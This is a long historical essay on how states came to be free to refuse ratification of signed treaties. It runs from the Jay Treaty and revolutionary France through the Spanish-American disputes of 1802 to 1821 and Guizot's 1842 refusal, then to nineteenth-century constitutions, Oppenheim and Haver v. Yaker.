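The Senate consented on that condition on 24 June. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the vote was 20 to 10, exactly the two thirds that the Constitution required. The Senate set the condition because it disliked what Jay had agreed to, and the wording did not accuse him of exceeding his authority. Under the rules of Grotius, Bynkershoek or Vattel, disliking a treaty's terms was no reason to withhold ratification.

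Mount Vernon notes that Randolph considered such a "qualified ratification" new in diplomatic history. Washington decided that the amended treaty did not need a second Senate vote, because the partial approval implied final consent. Britain did not object to the change, but it kept nearly everything else that Jay had agreed, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it recognised a right to reject a signed treaty outright.

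### France, 1790 to Napoleon

In France the change began in a debate in May 1790, when the deputy Jérôme Pétion de Villeneuve asked how an executive that could not make the simplest law could have the right to make treaties with such serious consequences. Szymański interprets this as a new way of thinking, in which treaties resembled laws and therefore needed the lawmakers' agreement.

The decree of 22 May 1790 left the king to negotiate and sign treaties, but France would not carry out treaties of peace, alliance or commerce until the legislature had "ratified" them, meaning that it had approved them. Because the rule covered only whether France carried out a treaty, it did not clearly settle whether the king's own acts could bind France towards the other country. A foreign government could still have argued that France owed it performance even if the legislature refused approval.

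The constitution of 1791 widened the legislature's powers. After the monarchy fell, the National Convention, which governed the new republic, went further and made treaties invalid until it had examined, ratified and confirmed them. Szymański attributes this rule to a constitution of 1794, but France adopted no constitution that year, so the source is more likely a decree.

French full powers changed as well. The French ambassador in Switzerland received powers to negotiate with Prussia in the name of the representatives of the French people, who let him conclude peace only on condition of ratification. He also had instructions to warn the Prussian envoys that the Convention would have to ratify any treaty. Szymański dates these powers to 1792, which may be too early, because France and Prussia did not make peace until 1795.

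These powers fit poorly with the idea that the duty to ratify disappeared because a second body had to consent. The same assembly authorised the ambassador and reserved the right to judge his work, much like a seventeenth-century prince. Under the mandate theory, it would have owed ratification if it had issued powers in the usual form, but it avoided the duty by stating in them that it was not promising to ratify. A prince could have done the same, but princes had usually promised to ratify.

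Under Napoleon, French full powers returned to the wording of the absolute monarchy and again promised ratification. France finally dropped the promise only after the constitutional monarchy returned. Napoleon could promise to ratify because he had no independent assembly to worry about, and the promise gave his envoys' word more weight. A change of wording had been enough to free the Convention from the promise, but rulers who controlled both the instructions and the ratification had little reason to give it up.

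### The new wording in American treaties

American documents reserved ratification from the start of the 1790s. Article 14 of the Creek treaty of 1790 made the treaty binding on both sides only once the president had ratified it with the Senate's consent. In January 1792, when Washington nominated two commissioners to negotiate with Spain, he described their task as concluding a treaty while "saving to the President and the Senate their respective rights" over ratification.

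The full powers that American envoys took to France in 1797 were more explicit. Szymański reports that the envoys could negotiate with the French Republic's ministers but had to send the result to the president, who would give the final ratification if the Senate gave its advice and consent. The French therefore had notice that ratification might never come, whereas Queen Anne had promised the Dutch in her full powers of 1703 that she would ratify.

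Even under Grotius's strict version of the mandate theory, the warning removed the duty to ratify, because an envoy who showed powers like those of 1797 had no open authority to commit his country. The warning also answered Pius II's complaint against Florence, since a French minister in 1797 could read about the Senate before bargaining.

Treaties themselves began to include similar terms. Szymański notes that scholars regard article 7 of a convention between Spain and the United States, signed at Madrid on 11 August 1802, as one of the earliest examples. The convention concerned compensation for the two countries' citizens, and article 7 provided that it would have no force until both parties had ratified it. Earlier treaties had contained much the same rule, including the Creek treaty of 1790, the Jay Treaty, and the treaty that Spain and the United States signed in 1795.

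Article 7 required ratification. It contained no promise to ratify like the one the envoys at Lisbon had given in 1703, but it also did not state that either government was free to refuse. A government that wanted the treaty could still appeal to the old duty to ratify, and Spain and the United States soon quarrelled over this convention.

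## 1802 to 1842: the disputes that broke the duty to ratify

Spain and the United States signed a convention at Madrid on 11 August 1802 to compensate American shipowners. Hayden explains that French privateers sailing from Spanish ports had captured hundreds of American vessels during the recent naval war between the United States and France, and that Spanish courts or French consuls in Spain had wrongly condemned them. Spain admitted responsibility for what its own subjects had done. The convention sent those claims to a joint commission in Madrid and left the claims about French conduct for later negotiation. Pedro Cevallos, the Spanish foreign minister, signed for the king, and Charles Pinckney, the American minister in Madrid, for the United States.

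### The claims convention and the Senate's delay

Thomas Jefferson, by now president, sent the convention to the Senate in January 1803. Many senators wanted Spain to pay for the French seizures as well. On 3 March the Senate voted 13 to 9 for the convention, two votes short of the required two thirds, according to Voteview's *7th Congress > Senate > Vote 85*. The Senate then reconsidered, so the convention was neither approved nor finally rejected.

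James Madison, the secretary of state, told Pinckney to use the senators' doubts to press Spain for an extra article on the French seizures. Cevallos resisted, with some help from American lawyers. Spanish agents had put the question to five of them in Philadelphia and New York, using the letters A, B and C for Spain, France and the United States, and all five had answered that A owed C nothing for what B's subjects had done. When this became known in the Senate, a Senate committee suggested a prosecution for interfering in a foreign negotiation, but the full Senate took no action.

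In December 1803 Jefferson asked the senators whether it was worth delaying the compensation Spain had already conceded, if Spain did not now take advantage of "the lapse of the period for ratification". The convention set no deadline and required only that ratifications be exchanged as soon as possible, but Jefferson evidently thought the American delay might have given Spain a way out. The Senate consented on 9 January 1804, and the United States ratified the same day, seventeen months after signature.

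By then relations had worsened. The United States had bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and in February 1804 Congress passed the Mobile Act, which set up an American customs district in West Florida, which Spain still held. On 2 July Cevallos wrote to Pinckney that the king would ratify only if the Americans revoked the Mobile Act, gave up the article that kept the French claims alive, and allowed Spanish claimants more time. The United States would not agree.

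### Madison's argument that only Spain had to ratify

Madison gave the American answer on 15 October 1804 in a letter to the Marquis of Casa Yrujo, the Spanish minister to the United States. He had to explain why the king of Spain could not attach conditions to his ratification, even though the Senate had attached conditions to the Jay Treaty and had just taken a year to decide on this convention.

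He explained that the Senate shared in the decision to ratify but had no part in the negotiation. It had not issued Pinckney's powers or written his instructions, so his signature could not commit it. The king of Spain had controlled both negotiation and ratification. Once his minister had signed within his authority, the king had in effect agreed, and could not refuse to ratify simply because he had changed his mind.

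Under the old rules this was a good argument, and the facts made it stronger. Cevallos, who announced the refusal, had signed the convention himself as foreign minister in the king's capital, so Spain could hardly blame a distant envoy for misunderstanding his orders. None of his conditions for ratifying concerned a breach of instructions. The Mobile Act was a serious grievance, but the United States passed it eighteen months after the signature, and the older writers had not clearly accepted later disputes as a reason for refusing.

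The American position had weaknesses too. If the convention obliged Spain to ratify from August 1802, Spain was bound for seventeen months while the United States was free to accept or refuse. The American government had also used that time to ask for more than Pinckney had obtained. A ruler who promised to ratify under these conditions got no promise in return, and would have had good reason to stop making such promises.

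Madison's argument also justified refusal only by the Senate. The president controlled American negotiations just as the king controlled Spanish ones, so on Madison's reasoning the president could not freely refuse either. James Monroe and William Pinkney signed a commercial treaty in London on 31 December 1806 that contained no protection against impressment, the British practice of seizing sailors from American ships, although their instructions required one. Jefferson never sent the treaty to the Senate. Because his envoys had departed from their instructions, his refusal was consistent with the old duty to ratify, and it does not show what he would have done with an unwelcome treaty that followed his instructions.

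### The opposite argument in London

While Madison was telling Spain that it owed ratification, his envoy in London was defending an American decision to ratify only part of a treaty. On 12 May 1803, Rufus King, then the American minister there, and Lord Hawkesbury, the British foreign secretary, had signed a convention on the borders between the United States and British North America. Its fifth article drew a line from the Lake of the Woods to the nearest source of the Mississippi. King had drafted it before he knew of the Louisiana purchase, which France and the United States had agreed on 30 April. Some senators feared the line would cut into the new territory, and on 9 February 1804 the Senate struck out the article.

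Madison had not wanted the Senate to do this, but he instructed Monroe, King's successor in London, to obtain British agreement. He argued mainly that neither negotiator had known about the purchase, so it would be unreasonable to let the convention limit rights that the United States had gained from France. Cevallos was making a similar argument from changed circumstances about the Mobile Act.

Monroe put the case to Lord Harrowby, the new foreign secretary, who called the practice of ratifying treaties with exceptions "new, unauthorized and not to be sanctioned". Monroe answered that Britain had accepted a similar change to the Jay Treaty, and that a treaty was not binding, or even a treaty, until it was ratified. Harrowby said there were other opinions on this point. He also seemed to imply that failing to ratify seriously injured the other side.

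Monroe and Harrowby were partly arguing about different points. Monroe denied that the convention was binding yet, while Harrowby complained that the United States had not ratified all of it. Hayden thinks Harrowby was stating the accepted law of the time. Harrowby also suspected that the Americans wanted to drop the article because they had found it did not suit them, which was not a valid reason under the old rule.

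In November 1804 the British government told its minister in Washington that it could never accept the practice of ratifying some parts of a convention and rejecting others. Monroe tried again in 1806 with Charles James Fox, who was more courteous but did not ratify the convention either, and it lapsed. Hayden calls this the only time a government refused an amended American treaty purely on principle, but he suspects that Britain had come to regret the agreement and was glad of an excuse to drop it. The principle did not hold for long. Sweden, for instance, accepted the Senate's changes to a treaty of 1816.

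Monroe had already left for Madrid. Jefferson signed the letter presenting him to the king of Spain on 14 October 1804, the day before Madison wrote to Yrujo. Monroe had told Harrowby that an unratified treaty was no treaty, and he now had to deal with a government that would not ratify one. His mission failed. *Foreign Relations*, the diplomatic part of the American State Papers, lists the correspondence as a full discussion of compensation and boundaries "without producing a beneficial result".

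Spain ratified the claims convention without changes on 9 July 1818. *Convention for Indemnification of 1802 Between Spain and The United States* dates the exchange of ratifications to 21 December, more than sixteen years after signature. The commission in Madrid never settled any American claims, because two months after the exchange the two countries cancelled the convention in a much larger treaty.

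### The Florida treaty and the king's promise

John Quincy Adams, President Monroe's secretary of state, signed the larger treaty with the Spanish minister, Luis de Onís, in Washington on 22 February 1819. Spain gave up Florida. In return, the United States took over its citizens' claims against Spain, up to five million dollars, and the two countries agreed on a border that ran to the Pacific. The Senate consented within two days, according to *Treaty of Amity, Settlement, and Limits*, and the United States ratified on 25 February. The two sides had six months to exchange ratifications.

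Onís held full powers of the old kind, in which King Ferdinand VII promised, on his word as king, to approve, ratify and carry out whatever Onís signed. The United States could therefore rely on a written promise as well as the general rules of international law, which made its case stronger than in 1804.

The dispute began over enormous tracts of Florida that Ferdinand had granted to three of his courtiers shortly before the treaty. The treaty upheld Spanish grants made before 24 January 1818 and cancelled later ones, and Adams had thought this cancelled all three. After the signing, the Americans learned that the grants might predate the cutoff. Onís confirmed in a letter of 10 March 1819 that he too had meant to cancel them. Adams then told John Forsyth, the American minister in Madrid, to deliver a declaration saying so when he exchanged ratifications. But Ferdinand did not ratify by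 the August deadline.

Spain's main objection was that the declaration tried to change a principal article of a signed treaty. It also complained that the American government had tolerated an armed expedition against Texas, which was then Spanish. Spain tried to show that American conduct had released the king from his duty to ratify, or at least justified a delay. It did not argue that a king could refuse whenever he liked, and it promised to send an envoy to Washington to ask for explanations.

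Adams accepted that the treaty was not complete without ratification, but he insisted that Spain was obliged to ratify it. In a letter to a congressional committee in December 1819, printed in the American State Papers, he compared a signed treaty to an agreement to sell land, which a court would enforce against a seller who backed out. Adams argued that because nations had no such court, a country that could not get justice through negotiation could use force, but only as much as the wrong justified.

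In this case that meant the United States could occupy Florida. It could take no more than the signed treaty gave it, and it would have to give Spain what the treaty promised in return. President Monroe asked Congress that month for authority to carry out the treaty in this way if the Spanish envoy's explanations were unsatisfactory.

This was a more drastic remedy than the older writers had usually proposed. Vattel had expected a prince who refused without good reason to lose his honour. Adams's claim was also hard to separate from American interests, because Spain could barely defend Florida and General Andrew Jackson had invaded it in 1818. Congress did not give Monroe the authority he wanted. France and Russia urged patience, and in the spring of 1820 he asked Congress to postpone the matter.

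### Spain's envoy and the second vote

The Spanish envoy, General Francisco Dionisio Vives, travelled to Washington through London, where he told Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, that he could convince the Americans that Onís had exceeded his instructions. This was the one excuse for not ratifying that everybody recognised. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* quotes an entry from Adams's diary in which he rejected it in advance, and gives his reasons: Onís had told him that his instructions would have let him give up the whole kingdom of Mexico, Yrujo had said ten times that Onís had a free hand, and the French minister in Washington had confirmed that Onís had not gone beyond his orders.

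These witnesses were useful to Adams because Ferdinand's orders to Onís were secret. Secret orders had troubled lawyers since Grotius, and Adams got around the difficulty only because Spanish officials had talked. Otherwise, Vives could have made his claim with little risk of being disproved.

In his talks with Adams, Vives mostly raised other demands. He wanted the United States to stop expeditions against Spanish territory and to promise not to recognise the Spanish colonies in the Americas that had declared independence. Adams refused to make that promise. Vives had no ratification to hand over, but he said he could promise, in the king's name, that ratification would follow as soon as his messenger reached Madrid.

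Adams's reply in May 1820 shows that the American position was far from treating the two sides equally. Because the six months had run out, he explained, the president could not accept a Spanish ratification on his own, and the Senate would have to decide again whether it wanted the treaty. The Americans thus held that the missed deadline gave the Senate a new chance to refuse but did not release Spain from its duty to ratify. Adams could defend this because Spain had caused the delay, but it was also a version of the arrangement Madison had described in 1804, under which the Senate, but not the king, could refuse.

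Meanwhile, a revolution in Spain forced Ferdinand to restore the constitution of 1812 in March 1820. Under that constitution, the king could not give up territory without the consent of the Cortes, the Spanish parliament. Ferdinand had made his promise in 1819 as an absolute monarch, and he could no longer keep it alone. By Madison's reasoning, the Cortes was free to refuse because it had not chosen Onís or written his instructions.

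The Cortes gave its consent, and on 24 October 1820 Ferdinand ratified the treaty in a document that expressly cancelled the three land grants. The Senate approved the treaty a second time on 19 February 1821, and the two countries exchanged ratifications on 22 February, exactly two years after the signing.

The United States thus got everything it had said Spain owed. The duty to ratify may not have produced this result, because Spain also had reason to fear losing Florida without compensation. But both governments still argued as if a duty existed. Spain gave reasons for its delay and Adams answered them one by one, which neither would have needed to do if ratification had been an entirely free choice.

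### Luxembourg and the German customs union

The next dispute was between two European monarchies, so neither side could attribute it to an unusual American constitution. William II of the Netherlands was also grand duke of Luxembourg, a separate state in the German Confederation. In 1841 his representatives signed a treaty with Prussia under which Luxembourg would join the Zollverein, the Prussian-led customs union. William then refused to ratify the treaty.

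Prussia relied on the old rule, because William's representatives had held proper powers and had signed on his behalf. It had reason to insist, because it had been negotiating for the other members of the customs union as well as itself, and a refusal left it with a deal it could not deliver.

The case for William was that ratification would serve no purpose if a ruler had to give it. Many people in Luxembourg opposed the customs union. The country had lost its western half to Belgium only two years earlier, and much of its trade still went to Belgium and France. On this view, a grand duke who reconsidered the treaty and found that it would hurt his subjects was using ratification for its intended purpose.

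William's defenders thus moved the sovereign's decision from when he issued the full powers to the end of the process, when he could see the finished text and hear what people thought of it. They did not need to show that anyone had disobeyed.

Under Prussian pressure, William soon accepted a new treaty, signed on 8 February 1842 and initially limited to four years. Luxembourg joined the customs union on 1 April. Prussia could regard this as William finally meeting his obligation, while William could reply that he had joined under a different treaty. As Sweden and the Dutch Republic had done in 1667, the parties settled the dispute by making another agreement, so no one had to decide which side had been right about the first.

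François Guizot, then France's foreign minister, gave the most influential defence of the right to refuse ratification. In his *Mémoires pour servir à l'histoire de mon temps*, he described ratification as a serious and real right. He argued that no treaty was complete until the parties had ratified it, and that a government was fully entitled to refuse if important new facts arose between signature and ratification and changed the circumstances in which the parties had made the treaty.

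Under Guizot's rule, a government could now admit that its envoy had followed every instruction and still decline to ratify, provided that something significant had happened since signature. The modern rule goes further by dropping that condition. Guizot had a strong personal interest in his own rule, because he was responsible for one of the best-known refusals to ratify of the century.

### France and the five-power treaty

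Britain and France had agreed in 1831 and 1833 that their warships could stop and search each other's merchant vessels in certain waters on suspicion of carrying slaves. On 20 December 1841 the two countries signed a treaty in London with Austria, Prussia and Russia that extended this right of search to all five powers and to a much larger part of the Atlantic. The French ambassador signed on Guizot's orders. The five governments were to exchange ratifications two months later.

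Britain had already seen an agreement of this kind fail after a legislature changed it. In 1824 it signed a slave trade convention with the United States, but the Senate removed the American coast from the area where searches were allowed, and Britain rejected the change. When the British complained, Henry Clay, who had succeeded Adams as secretary of state, replied in 1825 that the Senate's consent was indispensable and that they had known this from the beginning because they knew the American constitution.

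Guizot could not make that reply, because France's constitution, the Charter of 1830, let the king make treaties without a vote of parliament. The elected Chamber of Deputies could refuse money or laws that a treaty required, but King Louis-Philippe did not need its permission to ratify this one.

The treaty nevertheless met opposition there at once. Many deputies were still angry with Britain for joining the other three powers in an 1840 settlement over Egypt that excluded France. They also expected the right of search to mean mostly British officers boarding French vessels, because the British navy had far more ships at sea. In January 1842 the Chamber voted almost unanimously to add a passage to its formal reply to the king's speech, calling on the government to protect French commerce and the independence of the French flag.

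A supporter of the government had proposed these words, so Guizot could not dismiss them as an opposition attack. Although they were not an order and did not mention ratification, any ministry that ratified the treaty in spite of them risked losing its majority. On 20 February the other four powers exchanged their ratifications and left the protocol, the formal record of the exchange, open so that France could add its own later.

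Guizot had approved the signature himself, so he could not accuse his ambassador of anything. He instead argued that the Chamber's later vote was the kind of new and serious fact that justified a government in not ratifying. For some months he tried to find changes that would make the treaty acceptable in Paris. But the elections in the summer of 1842 did not soften the deputies' views, and in November France told the other powers that it would not ratify. They closed the protocol without France.

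Britain was disappointed, and its foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, had hoped until late in the year that Guizot would find a way to get the treaty ratified. Adams had claimed that Spain was legally obliged to ratify, but Aberdeen made no such claim about France, and no one proposed to force France to carry out the treaty. Relations between the two governments improved over the next few years. In 1845 they replaced the older search agreements with a plan under which each country would police its own ships off the African coast.

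The French refusal is better evidence of a changed rule than any earlier refusal. Spain in 1804 and 1819 had blamed American conduct, and Jefferson in 1807 could blame his envoys. William II had given way after a firm protest. France's government had wanted the treaty and had instructed its ambassador to accept its terms, yet France refused to ratify, and the other parties let the matter drop.

Britain's silence in this one case is limited evidence that it agreed with Guizot about the law. It may have kept quiet because it had little to gain from a protest. The four other powers could carry out the treaty among themselves, so they lost less than Prussia would have lost if Luxembourg had stayed outside the customs union. Aberdeen also wanted Guizot to stay in office, and a legal quarrel would have strengthened Guizot's critics in Paris.

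The refusal also showed that a parliament could change how ratification worked without having a constitutional share in treaties. The American Senate had a vote, on which Madison could base a legal distinction. The Chamber of Deputies could only make the ministers' position untenable, but this was enough to give the king a real choice about whether to ratify after signature. The effect on the other side was much the same, except that the American constitution gave clear warning of the Senate's role, while the French Charter in 1841 gave no sign that the treaty depended on the deputies.

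### The promise to ratify leaves British full powers

Rulers could also avoid these disputes by no longer promising to ratify. The promise in Onís's full powers had given Adams his best argument, because he could accuse Ferdinand of breaking his word. The United States had avoided this promise since the 1790s. British full powers had contained it under Queen Anne, but Britain apparently dropped it in 1842, the year of the French refusal. The timing suggests but does not prove a connection, because British ministers also had their own parliament to consider.

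Austria-Hungary continued to promise ratification in its full powers into the twentieth century. The promise can hardly have meant what it had in 1703, when a monarch could normally fulfil it alone. After 1867 the Austrian and Hungarian parliaments both had to approve commercial treaties, so a foreign diplomat who read the emperor's promise to ratify one would have known that the emperor needed their approval.

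## 1830 to 1914: parliaments, distance and the causes of the change

By the late nineteenth century, the monarchs of many states, including Austria-Hungary, needed a parliament's help to keep a promise to ratify a treaty. Between 1831 and 1891, constitutions in Belgium, Italy, Austria, Germany, France and Brazil gave legislatures a vote on some or all of the treaties that envoys signed. Over roughly the same period, lawyers came to agree that a government may refuse to ratify.

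Parliaments are the obvious explanation for this change, but slow communication is another possible one. For most of diplomatic history a government could not follow what its envoys were doing, because a letter to them and the reply took weeks or months. The government first saw the result at ratification, so it seems natural that it should have been free to reject it. The nineteenth century offers a test of the second explanation, because the telegraph removed most of the delay while parliaments went on gaining power.

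### Constitutions that gave legislatures a vote

Belgium, which had just broken away from the Netherlands, limited its new king's power in 1831. Article 68 of its constitution let him make treaties, but some had no effect until both chambers of parliament agreed. Other countries drew up similar lists of treaties that needed parliament's approval.

| Constitution | Treaties that needed the legislature's consent |
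|---|---|
| Belgium, 1831 | Commercial treaties, treaties that could burden the state or bind individual Belgians, and changes of territory |
| Italy, 1848 (originally the constitution of Sardinia) | Treaties that cost the state money or changed its territory |
| Austria, 1867 | Commercial treaties, and political treaties that burdened the state, bound individual citizens or changed its territory |
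| Germany, 1871 | Treaties on subjects that imperial legislation regulated |
| France, 1875 | Peace and commercial treaties, treaties involving state money or the status and property of French citizens abroad, and changes of territory |
| Brazil, 1891 | All treaties |

Most of the European lists cover things that a government could not have done at home without a law or a budget. Without these lists, a king who needed parliament's consent to change a tariff could have changed it by signing a treaty. Napoleon III did this in France. From 1852 his commercial treaties had the force of law, and in January 1860 he agreed with Britain to cut French tariffs, which his legislature would probably have refused to do. The French republic put commercial treaties on its list in 1875. The German clause of 1871 is an ancestor of Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, under which the Bundestag voted on the Kensington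 Treaty.

Parliaments usually did not vote on alliances, although an alliance could lead a country into war. French and Russian generals drew up a military convention in August 1892, and the two governments adopted it through letters exchanged in December 1893 and January 1894. The French chambers never voted on it. In Brazil, by contrast, every treaty the president concluded, including an alliance, was subject to a later decision by Congress.

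The timing of the vote mattered as much as the list. Under the French law of 1875, the president could ratify the listed treaties only after both chambers had voted. Ratifying before a vote had already led France into a dispute with the United States. In a treaty of July 1831, France promised the United States 25 million francs for ships that the French had seized under Napoleon I, and King Louis-Philippe ratified the treaty without a vote. In April 1834 the Chamber of Deputies refused to provide the money. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for authority to seize French property, and France paid only in 1836.

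The dispute raised the question of whether a ratification binds a state if its parliament has not given the approval that the constitution requires. Many writers thought that it does. Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912), a leading British textbook, argued that it does not, because a head of state who ratifies without that approval has exceeded his powers. Oppenheim also denied that the French case proved otherwise, since the United States had relied on the French government's admission that it owed the money. A government that waited for its parliament's approval before ratifying avoided the problem.

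Governments in the Americas used treaty clauses to warn each other before signature that a legislature might refuse ratification. Jones (1941), in *Constitutional limitations on the Treatymaking Power*, counts more than thirty treaties that South American states made between 1860 and 1913 with a clause requiring ratification in line with the parties' constitutions. A government that had agreed to such a clause could hardly complain of bad faith if the other side's legislature refused. These clauses remained unusual in Europe.

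### Britain without a clause

Britain had no constitutional rule of this kind. The Crown made and ratified treaties, and ministers needed Parliament only to change the law or spend money. The 1860 tariff treaty made Britain's commitments conditional on Parliament's assent. In 1890 Lord Salisbury's government also made the transfer of Heligoland, a North Sea island, to Germany subject to Parliament's assent, although critics disputed whether the Crown needed it.

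Parliament could also stop a ratification that ministers wanted. In February 1909 Britain and nine other naval powers signed the Declaration of London, which set rules on blockade and the capture of ships in wartime. By 1911 opponents were attacking its wording as ambiguous, and Oppenheim records that ministers offered to ratify only on the understanding that the drafting committee's official report settled the doubtful terms. But in December 1911 the House of Lords rejected a related bill that ministers needed to set up an international court for captured ships, and Britain never ratified the declaration. The negotiations had taken place in London, so ministers could not have blamed a distant envoy for the text.

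Constitutional clauses therefore explain only part of the change. Swaine argues in *International Foreign Relations Law* that from about the middle of the nineteenth century such clauses turned ratification from a formality, in which a sovereign confirmed his envoy's authority, into a legislature's vote on the merits of the agreement. This fairly describes France after 1875 or Brazil after 1891, but not Britain, or France in 1842, where the deputies blocked a treaty without having a formal vote on it. It also does not explain why governments could refuse treaties that the clauses did not list. In all these cases the cabinet depended on a parliamentary majority, and a clause was only one way in which that dependence affected treaties.

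The president of the United States did not depend on a majority in this way, but he too held back signed treaties. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* lists several that presidents never sent to the Senate, including one with Mexico in March 1853 on a passage across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, an extradition treaty with Colombia in 1872 and a trademark convention with Switzerland in 1885. In 1804 Madison had denied that the king of Spain had the freedom to hold back a signed treaty.

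### From permitted reasons to free discretion

Lawyers accepted this freedom slowly, at first only by adding to the reasons that justified a refusal. Henry Wheaton, an American diplomat, published his *Elements of International Law* in 1836, and it remained a standard handbook for decades. Besides the envoy's lack of authority, Wheaton accepted three reasons for refusal: the treaty had become impossible to carry out, which he took to include cases where performance would injure a third party's rights; both sides had been mistaken about an important fact; or circumstances on which the treaty depended had changed.

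Wheaton justified these grounds by arguing that each would release a state from a treaty it had already ratified, so each had to be a good enough reason not to ratify. But on this reasoning a signed treaty was almost as hard to leave as a ratified one. A government had no ground for refusal if it or its parliament simply disliked the terms.

In July 1878 the great powers met at the Congress of Berlin to revise the peace that Russia had imposed on Turkey that spring. The congress recorded that ratification, not signature, gives a treaty its final force. This shows only that a treaty needed ratification to bind, though people sometimes quote it as proof that states had become free to refuse. Bynkershoek had already taught in 1737 that ratification was necessary, and he still held that there was a duty to ratify.

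By the early twentieth century most writers had given up the idea of a legal duty to ratify. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* (1919) sorted writers into those who left ratification to a state's free discretion, those who found a moral duty to ratify and those who still found a legal one. Oppenheim had dismissed the legal duty in 1912, saying that probably no writer still believed in it, but he admitted in a footnote that Wegmann did. Wegmann's 1892 book on ratification argued that custom did not normally allow a state to refuse.

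Oppenheim mocked Wegmann for also holding that only ratification concludes a treaty, though Bynkershoek had combined much the same two positions. The stronger objection to Wegmann is that by 1892 governments and legislatures had refused to ratify many signed treaties, and the other side had seldom treated the refusal as a breach of law.

Oppenheim also saw no use in a moral duty to ratify. He argued that a state that refuses always has reasons that seem just to itself, and that the interests involved vary too much for anyone to list the good and bad reasons. His objection applies to Wheaton's list as well, because no court existed to decide whether circumstances had changed enough. Oppenheim relied instead on reputation, arguing that a state that kept refusing for no apparent reason would lose all credibility in negotiations and soon feel the effects.

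He gave two reasons for having ratification. Governments want to re-examine the whole effect of a treaty on their interests, which may change after signature or look different to the public than to ministers. They must also be able to withdraw if their parliaments withhold consent. He did not include the distance between a government and its envoy, which had been one of the main reasons for earlier writers.

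Refusing to ratify remained risky for a weak state. In January 1903 Colombia's representative in Washington signed a treaty that let the United States build a canal through Panama, then a Colombian province. In June, while the treaty was before Colombia's Congress, John Hay, the American secretary of state, warned Colombia that rejecting it or delaying too long would seriously damage relations between the two countries. The Colombian senate rejected it in August. In November Panama declared independence, American warships helped keep Colombian troops away, and about two weeks later Hay signed a canal treaty with the new state.

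Hay's pressure is weak evidence that a legal duty survived. The US Senate had done much the same to a canal treaty with Britain, which Hay signed in February 1900 and the Senate amended that December. Britain did not accept the amendments, and the two governments negotiated a new treaty in 1901. Oppenheim cites this case for the rule that ratifying a treaty with changes amounts to refusing it and offering a new one, which the other side may ignore. Under this rule, the American changes that Britain objected to in 1804 were not improper, because the Americans had declined one treaty and proposed another.

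Even this rule had exceptions when many states were involved. When France ratified the Brussels Act of 1890, an agreement against the slave trade, it left out twenty-three articles, mainly on the inspection of ships at sea, which had been contentious in Paris since the 1840s. The other powers let France take part on those terms.

### Ratification that reached back to signature

Many nineteenth-century lawyers thought that a treaty, once ratified, bound the two governments from the day of signature, although signature should not have created other duties if it no longer created a duty to ratify. *The Retroactive Effect of the Ratification of Treaties* (Jones, 1935) lists fourteen writers who accepted this doctrine, nine of them British or American, and seven who rejected it. An American attorney-general quoted the jurist Henry Halleck in support of it, although Halleck, as Jones points out,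 had definitely rejected it.

The doctrine resembles the rule in agency law that an agent's unauthorised act is usually treated as authorised from the start if the principal later approves it. For treaties, the rule also protected a government against a partner that stripped a territory of its value between signing it away and handing it over. Jones notes that the U.S. Supreme Court raised the question of Spanish bad faith in an 1850 case about land that Spain had granted after agreeing to return Louisiana to France.

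The best-known case to show the difficulty is a dispute over an inheritance. A Swiss man named Yaker emigrated to the United States, became a citizen and died in Kentucky in 1853, leaving land and no will. Kentucky law barred his relatives in Switzerland from inheriting the land because they were foreigners, so it went to his widow. But Switzerland and the United States had signed a treaty in 1850 that, according to the relatives, allowed them to inherit. The Senate had amended it, and the two countries exchanged ratifications only on 8 November 1855, two years after Yaker's death. The relatives sued in 1859.

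In *Haver v. Yaker*, from the term that began in December 1869, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a treaty binds the governments from the date of signature, but refused to apply this rule to private rights acquired before ratification. The judges explained that in the United States a treaty is also a law, that the Senate can change it before it becomes law, and that private citizens cannot know its contents while the Senate is considering it. They therefore thought it would be unjust to take land from a widow who had acquired it before the treaty bound her.

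Her lawyers had argued that the Senate considered treaties in secret, and that the article the relatives relied on might have been an amendment added long after Yaker's death. In that case, a rule dating the treaty from 1850 would have given force to words that nobody had signed that year.

The case concerned only private rights, so the judges did not need to decide what the governments owed each other, and they offered little argument for that part of the rule. Later American courts still repeated it. *Bush v. United States* (1894) held that treaties on purely national rights operate from signature unless they provide otherwise.

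Oppenheim doubted the doctrine that ratification takes effect from the date of signature. He reasoned that if ratification is what makes a treaty binding, it should normally have no effect on the period before it. But he considered the question mostly theoretical, because important treaties set their own starting dates. The doctrine did not restore the duty to ratify, since it applied only if ratification took place. A government could avoid obligations dating from signature by refusing to ratify, but one that intended to ratify was not entirely free in the months between signature and ratification.

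### What slow messages explain

The time between signature and ratification depended partly on distance. The treaty that ended the American War of Independence, for example, was signed in Paris on 3 September 1783 and gave the two sides six months to exchange ratifications. The text reached Congress in late November. Ratification needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, but a severe winter kept delegates away, and for weeks only seven states had enough delegates at Annapolis.

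Some members argued that seven states were enough because Congress was only ratifying the treaty, not making it. They assumed, as the mandate theory implied, that ratification merely confirmed a decision already made. Thomas Jefferson and his allies insisted on nine, since otherwise Britain might later discover the defect and use it to escape the treaty. As a compromise, Congress prepared to send a ratification by seven states for use only if Britain refused to wait. Delegates from Connecticut and South Carolina then arrived, and Congress ratified on 14 January 1784. It sent three copies with separate couriers in case some were lost, but the exchange took place only in May, two months after the deadline. Britain accepted the late exchange.

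The War of 1812 ended in a similar way. American and British envoys signed the peace at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814. They agreed that fighting would stop only when both sides had ratified, and that the treaty would bind them only if neither side changed it when ratifying. The second condition was a sensible precaution for Britain after its experience with the Senate. The British government ratified within days. The treaty reached Washington on 14 February 1815, the Senate approved it unanimously on 16 February, and the two governments exchanged ratifications the next day. Travel took all but three of the fifty-five days between signature and exchange, and during that time the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans.

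Distance also made envoys more independent. In 1803 Robert Livingston and James Monroe had authority to buy New Orleans and land to its east. When France offered the whole of Louisiana, getting an answer from Jefferson would have taken at least about three months, so they accepted without asking him. Under the old rules Jefferson did not have to ratify, because the envoys had gone beyond their powers, but he wanted the land and ratified.

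President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist to make peace with Mexico, then ordered him home in October 1847. The order took almost six weeks to arrive, and Trist stayed because he decided that a chance of peace was about to disappear. On 2 February 1848 he signed a treaty that gave the United States California and much of what is now the American southwest. Polk was furious, but he sent the treaty to the Senate, partly because its boundary matched the instructions Trist had received in April 1847. A faster order would have stopped the negotiation, but the delay left Polk to choose between a treaty he had not authorised and a longer war.

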